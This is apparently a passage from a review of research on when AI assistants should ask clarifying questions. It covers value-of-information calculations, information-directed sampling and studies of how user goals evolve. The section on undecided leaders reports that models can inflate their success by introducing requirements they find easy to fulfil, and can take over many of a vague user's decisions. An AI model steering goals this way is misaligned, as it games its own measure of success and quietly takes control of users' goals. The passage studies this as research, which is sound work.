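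The models' mistakes often came from taking instructions literally. When the leader asked for help with a red door but a blue door also blocked her gem, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with two examples often treated the red door as the only one she needed help with. People made mistakes too. In the hardest puzzle, the leader asked for a red key while walking towards a blue one, and only 56% of participants understood what she wanted. Some tried to fetch a second red key from behind a locked blue door.

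The models also had to label each instruction as clear or unclear. GPT-4o recognised all twelve unclear instructions, but its scores imply that, even with seven examples, it also called five of the eight clear ones unclear. With that error rate, an assistant that asked a question whenever an instruction seemed unclear would interrupt far too often.

### What an answer is worth

CLIPS can't ask questions and, like the door-opener and the ghost-hunting dog, it assigns no value to finding out more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest extending it to ask questions.

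Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a standard rule from decision theory to decide when a question is worthwhile. Let $V(b)$ be the expected reward of the best action under belief $b$, let $b_y$ be the belief after answer $y$, and let $c$ be the cost of interrupting. The net value of a question is

$$\sum_y P(y)\,V(b_y) \;-\; V(b) \;-\; c .$$

The follower asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive one.

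Suppose that the right help earns one point, the wrong help loses one, and the follower thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the goal is breakfast. If it acts now, it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. If the mother is certain to answer truthfully, it can expect 1 point after asking. Asking therefore adds 0.6 expected points, so the follower should ask if the penalty for interrupting her is less than 0.6 points.

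A less reliable answer is worth less. If she answers correctly 90% of the time, the follower can expect 0.8 points after asking, so the question is worth 0.4. At 70%, the question is worth nothing, because "breakfast" only confirms what the follower was already going to do and "soup" makes the two meals equally likely. The calculation also assumes the follower knows how to act on the answer, which agents in *ColorGrid* often failed to learn even when they could see the goal colour.

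The value of asking depends as much on the penalty for wrong help as on the follower's uncertainty. If wrong help loses thirty points, a follower with a belief of 0.96 is still better off doing nothing, so a truthful answer is worth a full point to it, more than at 0.7 with the smaller penalty. If a follower can't tell pancakes from waffles but is about to fetch plates, which both need, it gains nothing by asking. BALI decides whether to ask based on its uncertainty about the goal, so it doesn't account for how much the answer would improve its help.

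Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. A correct diagnosis earned ten times as many points as a correctly guessed animal, and a fixed confidence threshold does not adjust for that difference. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and cost.

### Acting first and taking corrections

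If the leader can easily correct the follower's mistakes, the follower may not need to ask a question. Suppose she always corrects a mistake, the pair loses one point for the correction, and they then get the full reward. With a belief of 0.7, the follower can expect 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 points if it acts immediately. A question is now worth 0.3 points instead of 0.6.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into a language-model assistant called REVOIR. The assistant lists several possible intentions, predicts how the user would answer a question or correct an action under each one, and picks the option with the higher expected value. In household tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56 to 59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about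 a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. When users could correct answers with little effort, it often found that a question would add nothing. Language models without this method asked fewer questions the more they reasoned, so they did not learn when to ask from extra reasoning alone.

All of this depends on a number for how much an interruption burdens the user, which designers usually have to guess. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person who supervises several tasks at once. Answering a question about one task takes time from the others, so an agent may do better to look for the missing information itself, or to do other work while it waits for an answer. Agents do respond to a rough description of the burden. In *LHAW* (2026), each question improved the results more when the instructions described the user's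 time as valuable.

### Answers that stay useful

At a belief of 0.7, a question that costs a full point isn't worthwhile for a single action, because the answer is worth only 0.6. If the same goal applies many times over, though, one answer can improve every later action. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, study an agent in this position. It chooses among the same options again and again without ever seeing the reward, and it can use a turn to ask the person about her preferences, which loses a point. Their rule, *information-directed sampling*, picks the mixture of actions that minimises

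$$\frac{(\text{expected loss this turn})^2}{\text{information gained this turn}},$$

where the loss is the shortfall from the best possible action.

In the breakfast example, a follower that acts on a belief of 0.7 falls short by 0.6 points on average, and it learns nothing from acting if it doesn't see the reward. Asking loses a point on a turn that could have earned one, so it falls short by 2. The ratio is lowest when the follower asks with probability 0.6 / (2 − 0.6), or about 43%. At a belief of 0.95, that probability falls to about 5%.

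Two simpler approaches fail in this setting. *Thompson sampling*, a popular method for learning by trial and error, chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one available. Asking a question always loses a point, so it is never the best action in itself, and Thompson sampling never chooses it. The second approach is to ask all the questions first and then only act, but an agent that does this may settle on the wrong option and repeat it forever. Jeon and Van Roy proved that both approaches can keep losing reward at a constant rate, while with information-directed sampling the average loss per turn shrinks towards zero.

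Their proof assumes that the person's preferences stay the same. If they change, an earlier answer goes out of date. With two meals and a 10% chance of a switch before each step, the follower's belief in a truthful answer falls from 1 to 0.90 after one step and to about 0.70 after four, unless it sees further evidence. A new answer is then worth up to 0.6 again. The person's actions can help the follower check whether her last answer still applies.

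Sometimes the pair can't talk, like the masons on a noisy building site, or they can but helping would be quicker than asking. If asking a question and undoing a mistake each take ten seconds, an assistant that is 70% sure of the goal loses three seconds on average by guessing and ten by asking. The agreed code in the repeated game could also be too slow. BALI could talk, but in its physical trials it needed 12 to 14 seconds of computing at every step, so a person in a hurry might have finished the step herself.

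### A leader who hasn't decided

These calculations assume that the leader has an answer to give. CLIPS also assumes that she has already made a plan and that her sentence summarises it. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, examined 638 real conversations in which people used chatbots for programming, data analysis, writing and planning. They split each goal into small, checkable requirements, such as including a rest stop after lunch in a day's itinerary. They then used language models to trace who introduced each requirement and what prompted it. In manual checks, these judgements were right more than 90% of the time.

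People began with some requirements, and more emerged as the work went on. The chatbots made only 11 to 26% of the contributions that shaped the goals, and they rarely changed the overall aim. They had more influence over the details, and in data analysis they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did.

The chatbot's responses also affected what users asked for. The researchers looked at a small sample of requirements that users had introduced after some influence from the chatbot. In 60% of them, the chatbot had first produced something for the user to react to, such as a draft. Someone planning a day out may not think of a rest stop until she sees how full the afternoon is. If asked about breaks at the start, she might have guessed or given no answer. So a draft can be more useful than a question if it is easy to change.

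The basic game assumes that the goal exists before the follower does anything. If the follower's suggestions become part of the goal, that assumption fails, and the follower can raise its score by suggesting things it finds easy. Kim and colleagues found signs of this in simulations. The models met 75% of the requirements they had introduced themselves, but only 63% of those from the simulated user. Much of the difference came from requirements that a model introduced and fulfilled in the same turn. Without those, the 75% fell to about 62%. The number of requirements had almost no correlation with the quality of the finished work.

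A vague leader gives the follower more room to do this. When the simulated users gave only loose directions, the models' share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70%. Real users may not notice this. Nine of the ten people who reviewed an analysis of their own travel-planning conversations discovered things about the collaboration that they had missed. Several were surprised by how many decisions the chatbot had made for them.

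Language models also have trouble when users develop their goals openly. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) turned ordinary test questions into conversations in which the user reveals, revises or redirects the request over several turns. Models from several families did substantially worse in these conversations than when they received the full request at the start, even though the user stated each change rather than switching goals silently.

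*DiscoverLLM* (2026) trains a model by rewarding it for helping a simulated user work out what she wants, as well as for drawing out wishes she already has. The trained models did this better in three kinds of task, and the improvement held with real users. The simulated user still needs a goal to discover, so the method suits people whose preferences are vague better than people who could reasonably end up wanting several different things.

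### Keeping stated and inferred goals together

*Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft, November 2026) proposes that workplace AI systems keep a lasting record of what each person is trying to achieve. The record would combine goals that people state with goals that the system infers from documents, messages and other activity, and mark which goals the person has endorsed and which are only guesses. It would also link small tasks to the larger purposes they serve, and change as the work goes on.

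Each source makes up for a weakness in the other. People asked to list their objectives often leave out some that they later recognise as important, and inference can suggest these. But a system that infers goals from past activity may explain what someone has done and still be wrong about what she wants next. Molinaro and colleagues therefore want people to revise and endorse the inferred goals. They cite a study in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on equally relevant ones written by an AI.

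The proposal has not been tested in experiments and would be hard to put into practice. An employer could use such a record to monitor staff, so the authors want limits on who can see it. Asking people to confirm every change would also become a burden. The assistant could use the value of a question to choose what to confirm. For example, an assistant summarising a report can guess the format and wait for a correction, but it should check who the summary is for before sending it to anyone.
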